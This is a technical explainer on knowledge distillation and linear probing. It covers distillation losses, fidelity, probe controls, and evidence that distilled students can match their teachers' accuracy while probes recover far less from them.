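# Linear probes on distilled neural networks: what a low probe accuracy does and does not show

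## What do distillation and linear probing do?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and needs less computation to run. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to test whether some property of the input, such as the colour of a bird's crest, can be easily read from them. A student can match its teacher's performance on a task even when a linear probe recovers far less from the student than from the teacher. Whether this gap means that the student solves the task in a different way depends on what exactly distillation and probing do.

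Both techniques are used in practice. Large language models need a great deal of memory and computation, and Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, describe distillation as pivotal to running them where resources are short. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, point to its "widespread use" and add that its effects on a network's internal workings remain poorly understood. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the deployment of probes to catch misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's language model. They studied prompts asking for help with cyber-attacks. Their best probes did about as well as classifiers built by prompting a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because a probe reuses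 numbers the monitored model has already computed. A developer who replaces a large model with a distilled one therefore has a practical reason to ask what a probe will find in the new model.

### From activations to probabilities

A neural network classifier processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for a given input is called its activation vector. This vector represents a point in a space with one dimension per number.

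The last activation vector before the output has a name of its own, the embedding, written $f(x)$ for an input $x$. For every label $y$ the network also holds a vector of the same length, the unembedding $g(y)$. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the logit, which is the network's score for that label:

$$u_y(x) = f(x)^\top g(y)$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

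$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_y(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}(x))}$$

Suppose a bird classifier gives an image the logits 3, 1 and 0 for wren, sparrow and finch. The softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so anyone comparing two networks' logits first centres them by shifting each set so that it sums to zero. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad family of models in this way, including many image classifiers and language models, whose "labels" are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

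### Copying the teacher's outputs

The standard form of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The goal was to transfer the accuracy of a large network, or of many networks averaged together (the teacher), to a network small enough to deploy (the student). The probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot". A student trained only on the correct label doesn't get this information.

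The difficulty is that a confident teacher gives the wrong labels probabilities very close to zero. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and for another 2 the figures might be the other way round. Differences of that size barely affect the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided all the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

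$$p^{T}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_y(x)/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}(x)/T)}$$

At $T = 4$ the bird classifier's probabilities soften from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to about 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. The student uses the same temperature during training and goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's softened probabilities $p_t^T$ to its own, $p_s^T$, averaged over the training inputs:

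$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} p_t^{T}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_t^{T}(y \mid x)}{p_s^{T}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The loss is zero only when the teacher's and student's probabilities match. It weights each label's log-ratio by the probability the teacher gives that label. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence by a term that does not depend on the student. Developers often add a second term that rewards the correct label. Since the gradients of the softened term shrink as $1/T^2$, developers multiply that term by $T^2$ to keep the two terms balanced.

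A teacher's softened outputs evidently transfer a lot to the student. In the original test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected its bias against the missing digit, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

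There is an older alternative, which Hinton and colleagues credit to Rich Caruana and his collaborators: skip the softmax and train the student to minimise the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. The two methods are closer than they look. Write $z_i$ for the student's logit for label $i$, $v_i$ for the teacher's, and $k$ for the number of labels. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to $z_i$ is the difference between the student's and the teacher's softened probabilities, divided by $T$. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $\exp(z_i/T)$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$, and if the logits are centred the denominator of each softmax is close to $k$. What remains is

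$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{kT^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

which is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared difference. So logit matching is distillation in the limit of high temperature. At lower temperatures the KL loss pays much less attention to labels whose logits lie far below the average. Hinton and colleagues were openly unsure whether that was good or bad, since such logits may be mostly noise or may carry useful knowledge. In their trials with a very small student, intermediate temperatures worked best.

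Nielsen and colleagues turn the squared difference into a measure of how far apart two networks are. Their logit distance is the root mean squared difference between the centred logits:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert u_t(x) - u_s(x)\rVert^2}$$

Unlike the KL divergence, it gives an error on a very improbable label the same weight as an equal error on the likeliest one.

### Accuracy and fidelity

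A student's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with the teacher's. Two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them if they err on different inputs.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity by the share of inputs on which teacher and student rank the same label first and by the average KL divergence between their predictions. Raw agreement needs careful interpretation because it also depends on accuracy. They show this with three hypothetical, unrelated networks that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The 95% network agrees with the 75% network on at least 70% of inputs and with the 55% network on at most 60%, purely because good networks tend to give the same (correct) answer. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how well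 one teacher agreed with students distilled from another. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

The main result concerned students with the same architecture as their teacher, for which the teacher's own weights are a perfect solution. As expected, a small network trained on MNIST agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, given enough examples. But a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, agreed with its teacher on only 77.2% of test images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Even on the images used for distillation, agreement was only 78.95% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000.

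Lack of capacity cannot explain this failure, which Stanton and colleagues traced to optimisation. They initialised the student with a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, the trained student disagreed substantially with the teacher, but at 37.5% their agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

Later studies give mixed results on how much distillation increases fidelity and whether greater fidelity goes with better performance. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), which covers the classification of particle sprays in a collider, reports that distillation lowered the KL divergence for all 30 teacher–student pairs, by more than half on average. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that when students had the teacher's own architecture, greater fidelity went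 with greater gains from distillation, although fidelity always fell short of 100%. Across the four pairs in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), however, agreement stayed flat while the gains in accuracy varied. Ramesh and colleagues distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and raised the average performance of the smaller ones by up to 10%, but on mathematical reasoning they found no significant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. A good task score is thus weak evidence of close imitation, and *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that task scores should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

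Fidelity also measures only the networks' outputs. Comparing their internal activations requires a different measure, because the individual entries of the two networks' activation vectors need not correspond. Nielsen and colleagues use the mean canonical correlation, a score from 0 to 1 that reaches 1 when one set of activations is a linear transformation of the other. Stanton and colleagues compared their ResNet-20 teachers and students using another similarity score, centred kernel alignment. It was between 0.88 and 0.95 at the network's three stages, although the teachers and students disagreed on almost a quarter of the test images.

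### Reading a property from the activations

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Like a thermometer, a probe takes a reading without changing the network.

The procedure begins with a trained network whose weights the researcher freezes. The researcher then picks a layer, runs a collection of inputs through the network and saves the activation vector $h$ that each one produces there. In a language model there is a vector for every token, so the researcher must also pick a position in the text or average over positions. Next, each saved vector gets a label for the property of interest. This property is the concept, and it may be quite different from the label the network was trained to predict. A logistic regression then learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$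 that predict the concept from the vector:

$$P(\text{concept present} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w^\top h + b))}$$

For a concept with several values, such as crest colour, the probe has one weight vector per value and uses a softmax instead of the logistic function. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it.

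A probe for "has a red crest" on a layer with only two activations per image might have $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. An image with activations $(1.2, 0.4)$ gets a score of $2.4 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.82, so the probe predicts yes. An image with activations $(0.3, 0.9)$ scores $-0.8$, a probability of 0.31, so the probe predicts no. If the probe is right on 170 of 200 held-out images, its accuracy is 85%. If a new probe, fitted in the same way to the student, is right on 116 of them, its accuracy is 58%, and the probe gap between teacher and student is 27 percentage points.

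A concept is linearly decodable from a layer when a probe recovers it on held-out inputs better than suitable baselines, such as a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Haskins and Adams fitted probes at every layer of two language models to predict items in a sequence of numerals, and took a sharp rise in accuracy at a layer as a sign that the information had become linearly decodable there. Kramár and colleagues probed a single layer near the middle of the model. Their simplest probe computes $w^\top h$ for every token in the prompt and averages the results. The system can intervene when the resulting probability exceeds a threshold.

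None of this alters the network's computation. The mechanism behind an output is the sequence of internal computations that causes it, and establishing a mechanism requires an intervention. In activation patching, a common intervention, the researcher replaces activations in one run with those from another and checks whether the output changes. Haskins and Adams scrambled the numerals in a prompt, replaced the resulting activations with those from the intact prompt one component at a time, and measured how far each replacement restored the right answer.

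### Why the task label is always decodable at the end

Alain and Bengio first trained probes to predict the same classes as the network itself. In a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe error was 99% on the raw input. It fell almost steadily with depth, to 51% late in the network and 31% after the final block. They explained that training directly optimizes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

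The last layer differs from the others because the network's output step is a linear classifier applied to it. The formula for a probe with several values is identical to the formula for the logits if the probe's weight vectors are the network's unembeddings and its constants are zero. This probe reproduces the network's predicted label on every input, so its accuracy on the true label equals the network's. A probe fitted from limited data may do slightly worse, even though weights that match the network's accuracy exist.

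If a student matches its teacher's accuracy, the task label must therefore be linearly decodable from the student's embedding with at least that accuracy. A large gap between teacher and student in probe accuracy for the task label at the embedding would suggest a fault in the probing. A real gap can appear only at earlier layers or for other concepts.

Earlier layers are hard to compare, partly because it is unclear which student layer to match with which teacher layer. DistilGPT2, the student that Haskins and Adams examined, has 6 layers and its teacher GPT2 has 12, so the sixth layer is the last in the student but only halfway through the teacher. A student may also do its most important computation at a greater relative depth than its teacher.

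For other concepts, the gap can appear even at the embedding, and even when the label fully determines the concept. In a toy example with four bird species, A and B have crests and C and D do not. A student with a two-dimensional embedding places A at the top, B at the bottom, C on the right and D on the left, with unembeddings pointing the same four ways, and classifies every bird correctly. No straight line separates A and B from C and D, so a linear probe for "has a crest" gets at most three of the four species right. A teacher with four dimensions, one for each species, classifies the birds equally well, but a probe on its embedding can identify every crested bird by adding the coordinates for A and B. Nielsen and colleagues report a probe gap at the embedding of real networks, in an experiment with bird images and attributes such as crest colour.

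## What does a linear probe's accuracy establish?

Researchers cite a probe's accuracy to support three different claims. Suppose a linear probe predicts crest colour from a network's activations. The first claim is that information about crest colour is present, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could recover it from the activations. The second is that the information is linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. The third is that the network uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information were removed.

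High probe accuracy on held-out images is evidence that the layer's activations contain information about the colour and that a linear boundary can recover it. It doesn't show that the network uses this information, because the researcher added the probe and the network's later layers may not depend on the direction it found. Low accuracy is evidence against linear accessibility, but it leaves largely open whether the information is present or used. A curved boundary might recover the colour where a flat one fails, and later non-linear layers might compute such a boundary.

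Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the difference between presence and accessibility exact. They start from a pile of intercepted messages in cipher. The mutual information between the messages and the enemy's plans (Shannon's measure of how much one reveals about the other) is high, since someone with unlimited computing power could break the cipher. A reader who can't break it learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use. For a concept $C$ and activations $h$, they take the lowest average log-loss that any predictor $q$ in the family can reach, and call the improvement over predicting without $h$ the usable information:

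$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid h) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(C \mid h)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid h)$$

When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear predictions of a numerical concept with a fixed Gaussian error, it is the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the concept's variance. For a yes/no concept, the natural linear family is logistic regression.

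The four bird species in the previous section show how much total information and linearly usable information can differ. If the species are equally common, "has a crest" carries one bit of information. Both networks' embeddings identify the species, so both contain the full bit. In the four-dimensional teacher, a logistic regression can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the linearly usable information is also one bit. In the two-dimensional student, crested species lie on one axis and the rest on the other. The best logistic regression there has all its weights at zero and gives every bird a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is zero. A probe that could square the coordinates would recover the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly non-linear encoding can have high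 total information but low usable information.

Processing an input can never increase its Shannon information about a concept, but it can increase the usable information, as decryption does. A bird's crest colour, for example, is already in the pixels, and a good network makes it easier to extract. Since teacher and student receive the same pixels, a gap in their probe accuracy mostly reflects how easy each network's layers have made it for a linear probe to extract the concept.

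There is also an argument for using linear probes in particular. The coordinates of an embedding are arbitrary, because a developer could rotate, stretch or shift them and adjust the output weights to compensate without changing any output. Whether a property appears accessible therefore shouldn't depend on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that any finite-dimensional family of probes that is stable under these changes must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree one. This stability is no longer guaranteed if the researcher adds a penalty on large weights, because stretching the coordinates changes which weights count as large. Researchers who use such a penalty on a teacher and a student should first bring the two models' activations to a common scale.

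### What a high score has to beat

The simplest baseline is to guess the most common value every time. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted linear probes to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The probe for named entities (such as people and places) was right 93.5% of the time, and the probe for the start of a phrase 85.1%. But most words are not part of a name, so the baseline is already right 86.1% of the time for named entities, compared with 59.3% for phrase starts. Despite its lower accuracy, the phrase-start probe beat its baseline by 25.8 percentage points, while the named-entity probe beat its baseline by 7.4.

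The next baseline is the same probe on the raw input or the earliest layer. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used a small non-linear probe to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. ELMo's bottom layer gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The probe reached 91.3% accuracy on that layer and 97.8% on the layer above, so most of the higher layer's accuracy came from knowing the word, without any context.

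Probing an untrained network separates the effect of training from that of architecture. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones, and the probe still scored 95.7%. So 4.4 of the 6.5 points between the word vectors and the trained layer came from random mixing of neighbouring words. Training mattered more for a harder concept, the type of phrase a group of words forms. There the probe scored 75.9% on the word vectors, 77.6% with random weights and 86.4% on the trained layer.

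The teacher and student each need their own untrained baseline because they differ in size. In the previous section's example, probe accuracy was 85% for the teacher and 58% for the student. If untrained copies scored 80% and 55%, training would have added only five points for the teacher and three for the student, and nearly all of the 27-point gap would come from architecture. A student that starts from pretrained weights should also be compared with those weights, since it may have inherited its decodable concepts rather than learned them from the teacher.

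### Control tasks and description length

A probe can also score well by memorising. If it can identify the word "walk" from the activations and has seen "walk" labelled as a verb, it can repeat the label without reading anything about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and then gave every occurrence of the word that tag, in training and test sentences alike. A new probe of the same kind learned these meaningless labels. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

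$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

On ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the control tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The linear probe's accuracy on the control tags shows that it could also memorise a good deal. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.2 points and raised its selectivity to 33.0.

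Comparing two sets of activations by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. The probe on ELMo's first contextual layer was more accurate than the probe on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it. A small gap in probe accuracy between a teacher and a student could have the same cause, with the student encoding less about the identity of the input but just as much about the concept.

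The original reasoning behind control tasks was that only the probe can learn random labels, so control accuracy measures the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. The probing method it introduces scored 74.5% on control tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't hold information relevant to random labels. That assumption is false because each control label depends on the word's identity, which the activations encode.

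In the bird example, the toy teacher gives each species its own dimension, so a linear probe can decode any assignment of crests to species, real or invented. The probe therefore has perfect accuracy for "has a crest" but zero selectivity. The teacher and student do differ in linear accessibility, but the teacher's high score doesn't show that it represents crests as such. It represents species, from which the probe can infer whether a bird has a crest.

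Recent work has kept the method and refined the controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its controls word by word, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to a shortcut in its data. Its probes predict whether an activation vector taken from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all vectors from a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, so that only position can help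 predict the label. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control. The average gain in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

The shuffled control also works well for teacher and student networks. If annotators have recorded the crest colour in each image, a researcher can shuffle the colours within each species and refit both the teacher's and the student's probes. If a probe is more accurate with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the extra accuracy comes from the crest in the picture and can't come from recognising the species.

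Voita and Titov proposed replacing accuracy with a measure of how hard the probe has to work. In their setting, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the concept labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels, the first $t_1$ labels cost $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both parties then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They refit the probe on the larger set and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels:

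$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$ mark the ends of the blocks and $\theta_i$ is the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels. The code is short if the probe can learn the concept from a few examples and long if it must memorise the concept case by case, even when the final accuracy is the same. Another version of the measure explicitly includes the length of the code for the probe's weights, and the two versions agreed closely in Voita and Titov's experiments.

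A probe on ELMo's bottom layer was more accurate on random control tags than on real ones, at 96.3% versus 93.7%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encoded noise better than grammar. The code length was correctly longer for the control tags, at 302 kilobits versus 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and code length never did. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses description-length probes. If probes on a teacher and student reached similar final accuracies, code length could reveal that the probe needs ten times as many examples to find the concept in the student as in the teacher.

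### Comparing a wide teacher with a narrow student

A student is often narrower than its teacher, and width alone changes what a linear probe can do. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the size of the effect. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, meaning that no unusual number of them lie on a common line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. There are $2^N$ ways to label them yes or no, and a linear classifier with a constant term can reproduce exactly

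$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

of these. Four points in two dimensions allow 14 of the 16 labellings. In the toy student, the two exceptions are "has a crest" and its opposite. Four points in four dimensions allow all 16.

Suppose the teacher's embedding has 1,024 dimensions, the student's has 128, and the researcher has 1,000 labelled images. Because $N$ is no larger than $d + 1$ for the teacher, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of the images, including pure noise. For the student, the share of labellings that a probe can fit equals the chance of getting at most 128 heads in 999 tosses of a fair coin, which is below one in $10^{130}$. This share falls from near one to near zero at around two images per dimension, and for the student it is exactly half with 258 images.

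Training accuracy is therefore useless for the comparison. Held-out accuracy is much safer, since a probe that has fitted noise will be at chance on new images, but it still depends on the network's width. A wide network gives the probe more directions to combine, and some of them may track the concept by accident. If words, species or near-identical photographs from the training set recur in the test set, memorised labels will raise held-out accuracy too. Width can also lower held-out accuracy, because a probe that estimates 1,025 parameters from 1,000 images may overfit, and the teacher will then look worse than it is.

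Evidence suggests that narrowness alone can lower a probe score. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, then probed them for whether a string contained a "c". As they varied the network's width from 10 to 600 units, task accuracy stayed about the same, but the probe did worse on the narrower networks. These networks were not distilled, yet they show the same pattern as a student that equals its teacher but probes poorly. The task was very simple and the probed property was irrelevant to it by design, but the result still suggests that any study of a narrow student should include a comparison network of the same size, trained on the correct labels alone. If that network has the same low probe score, copying a teacher did not cause the student's low score.

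A researcher can also equalise the dimensions before probing by projecting the teacher's activations down to 128. Principal component analysis keeps the 128 directions along which the activations vary most, so it may discard a concept that the teacher encodes cleanly but with little variance. Random projections don't favour high-variance directions, but they distort all the activations somewhat, so it makes sense to average the results over several. If the probe is still more accurate on the teacher after projection, the number of inputs to the probe cannot explain the gap. If the gap closes, the teacher's extra width may have caused it, or the projection may have damaged the teacher's activations. Testing intermediate dimensions such as 256 and 512 would help distinguish the two.

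Plotting held-out accuracy against the number of training examples helps compare the two probes without any projection. The 1,000 images give the student's probe about eight examples per dimension and the teacher's about one, so the teacher's would need 8,000 to match. If the accuracy gap shrinks steadily as both probes get more data, it reflects how many examples the concept takes to find, whereas a gap that levels off well above zero reflects what a linear probe can extract at all. Voita and Titov's code length summarizes such a curve in one number. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training data to 10% or 1% could raise selectivity on part-of-speech tags, because real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones.

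Another option is to limit the size of the probe's weights. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and depends on the lengths of the activation vectors, with no separate term for their dimension. However, vectors with more dimensions tend to be longer, so the limit can still depend on dimension indirectly.

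### Decodable information that the network does not use

Even a high probe accuracy with good controls leaves open whether the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) train probes on a teacher's activations to predict the right answer, then train the student to match the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's, a method they call Probe-KD. With the seven-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher, they report 52% accuracy for the probe and 45% for the teacher's own answers on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers each. Their detailed results are slightly lower, at 50.6% for a linear probe, 50.3% for a non-linear one and 44.7% for the teacher.

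The probe could thus get more right answers from the teacher's activations than the teacher gave. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from correct answers, whereas the teacher saw only five worked examples in its prompt. When Brown and Russell fine-tuned the teacher on the training set, it reached 52.3%. The probe also took in all 28 layers at once, or 100,352 numbers per problem. A linear probe with that many inputs could fit any set of labels for the 2,000 training problems in their largest comparison. But overfitting can't produce a high score on test problems. Training on the correct answers can't easily explain the score either, because a much smaller network that learned from the problem text and the same answers got only 29.3%. The probe's advantage also varies by benchmark. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the linear probe scored 70.1% and the teacher 71.4%.

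The result matters for distillation because a student that copies the teacher's outputs never receives the additional information in the teacher's activations. That information was hard to pass on even using the probe. Students that copied the non-linear probe averaged 29.4% on AQuA-RAT, compared with 26.6% for students that copied the teacher's outputs.

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a property remains decodable when it is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one experiment, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then fitted a small non-linear probe for tense on sentences in both tenses. In one typical network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In the same kind of network trained on an equally large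 set with mixed tenses, the probe was right 82.9% of the time, so its accuracy was almost the same whether or not the task needed tense.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy for tense in this type of network fell to between 61% and 64%. This was still above chance, and it was again almost the same whether or not the task needed tense. A teacher can therefore contain decodable concepts that it does not use to produce its answers, and a student that does not reproduce them may still solve the task the same way.

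To test whether BERT uses a property, Elazar and colleagues removed information about it from the activations. Their method, amnesic probing, starts by fitting a linear probe for the property. It then deletes the directions the probe relies on, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the same label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's output step. Deleting any directions may harm BERT's predictions, so as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their percentages for activations at BERT's last layer. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

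| Property | Constant guessing | Linear probe | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
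| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points, far more than the random deletion did. Removing phrase boundaries didn't lower it at all, although a probe could read them with over 83% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered the score. Six properties are few for estimating a correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that probe accuracy doesn't imply use at that layer. BERT may have used them earlier. The result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random deletion did.

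The large drops need more caution than the null results, because a procedure that removes too much exaggerates how much the model uses a property. That fault can't explain why phrase boundaries appeared unnecessary. To erase grammatical relations, the method deleted 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, and deleting as many random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes the differences between the average activations for each value of the property, and LEACE erases linear information with as little other change as possible. In two of three cases, random deletion did more harm than the original procedure, so those cases provide no evidence of use by the test of Elazar and colleagues. This never happened with the newer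 methods. The paper recommends starting with mean projection and then using LEACE where the results need checking.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that if a probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the information. That is too strong for a linear probe on an intermediate layer, because the later layers are non-linear and may extract what the probe could not. Even at the embedding, where only a linear step remains, a chance-level score shows only that this last step does not use the information. The toy student's earlier layers might detect a crest, use it to tell species A from species C, and pass on only the species. A linear probe on the embedding would then fail to detect the crest, even though the student used it to reach its answer.

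## What is the evidence that a student can match its teacher and still probe poorly?

The most direct evidence comes from distillation experiments by Nielsen and colleagues. Their students named bird species slightly more accurately than their teachers did. But a linear probe for features such as crest colour was right on 92% of images when given a teacher's embedding and only 6% when given a student's. Random guessing would be right on about 3%. The gap between teachers and students is far too large to be noise, but several design choices limit how far the result extends to other networks.

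### Birds with altered features

The experiment used the 38,400 synthetic bird images from *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025). Bader and colleagues made them to test concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable features from a picture and then use those predictions to classify it. They suspected that such a model often identifies the species first and then predicts the features that species normally has. So they generated birds with one feature altered, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

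An image generator asked for such a bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images in parallel, one of the target species and one of a bird with the desired feature, and linked the early steps so that the feature carried over. For each combination of species and feature, they used a second model to pick the clearest images and kept at most 50 of 500. Human annotators then checked samples. The final dataset covers 33 species and 32 features (Nielsen and colleagues count 33 features), with 50 images for each of 768 combinations.

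This design prevents a probe from inferring the concept from the species, the shortcut described in the previous section. Each species in SUB appears with about 23 different features, all equally often. Someone who knew only the species could therefore guess the feature correctly on at most 33 images in 768, or 4.3%. A probe that scores 92% must be using information about the feature itself.

Nielsen and colleagues used DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, to turn each image into 768 numbers. They then trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a 10-dimensional embedding, on those numbers. The teachers learned from both the species labels and the feature labels, so that both would be linearly decodable from the embedding. The students had the same architecture but learned only from the teacher's outputs for the 33 species.

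Nielsen and colleagues trained five teachers from different random seeds and, for each teacher, five students of each of three kinds. The KL students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and the L2 students minimised the squared distance between their logits and the teacher's. The L1 students minimised the sum of the absolute differences between the logits, which makes training more stable. The table gives the averages on test images.

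| Network | Species accuracy | Probe accuracy for the feature | KL divergence from teacher | Logit distance from teacher | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.5% | 92.3% | – | – | – |
| KL student | 92.9% | 5.5% | 0.645 | 373 | 0.417 |
| L1 student | 92.2% | 74.7% | 0.151 | 34.0 | 0.993 |
| L2 student | 91.9% | 72.4% | 0.173 | 32.0 | 0.994 |

The probe gap is 87 percentage points for the KL student, 18 for the L1 student and 20 for the L2 student. The probe on the KL student is 5.5% accurate, barely above the 4.3% that perfect knowledge of the species would allow. All the networks have embeddings of the same width, so extra directions in a wider teacher can't explain the gap. The three kinds of student also had the same teachers, training images and architecture, so the large difference between them comes from the loss and how training with it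 went.

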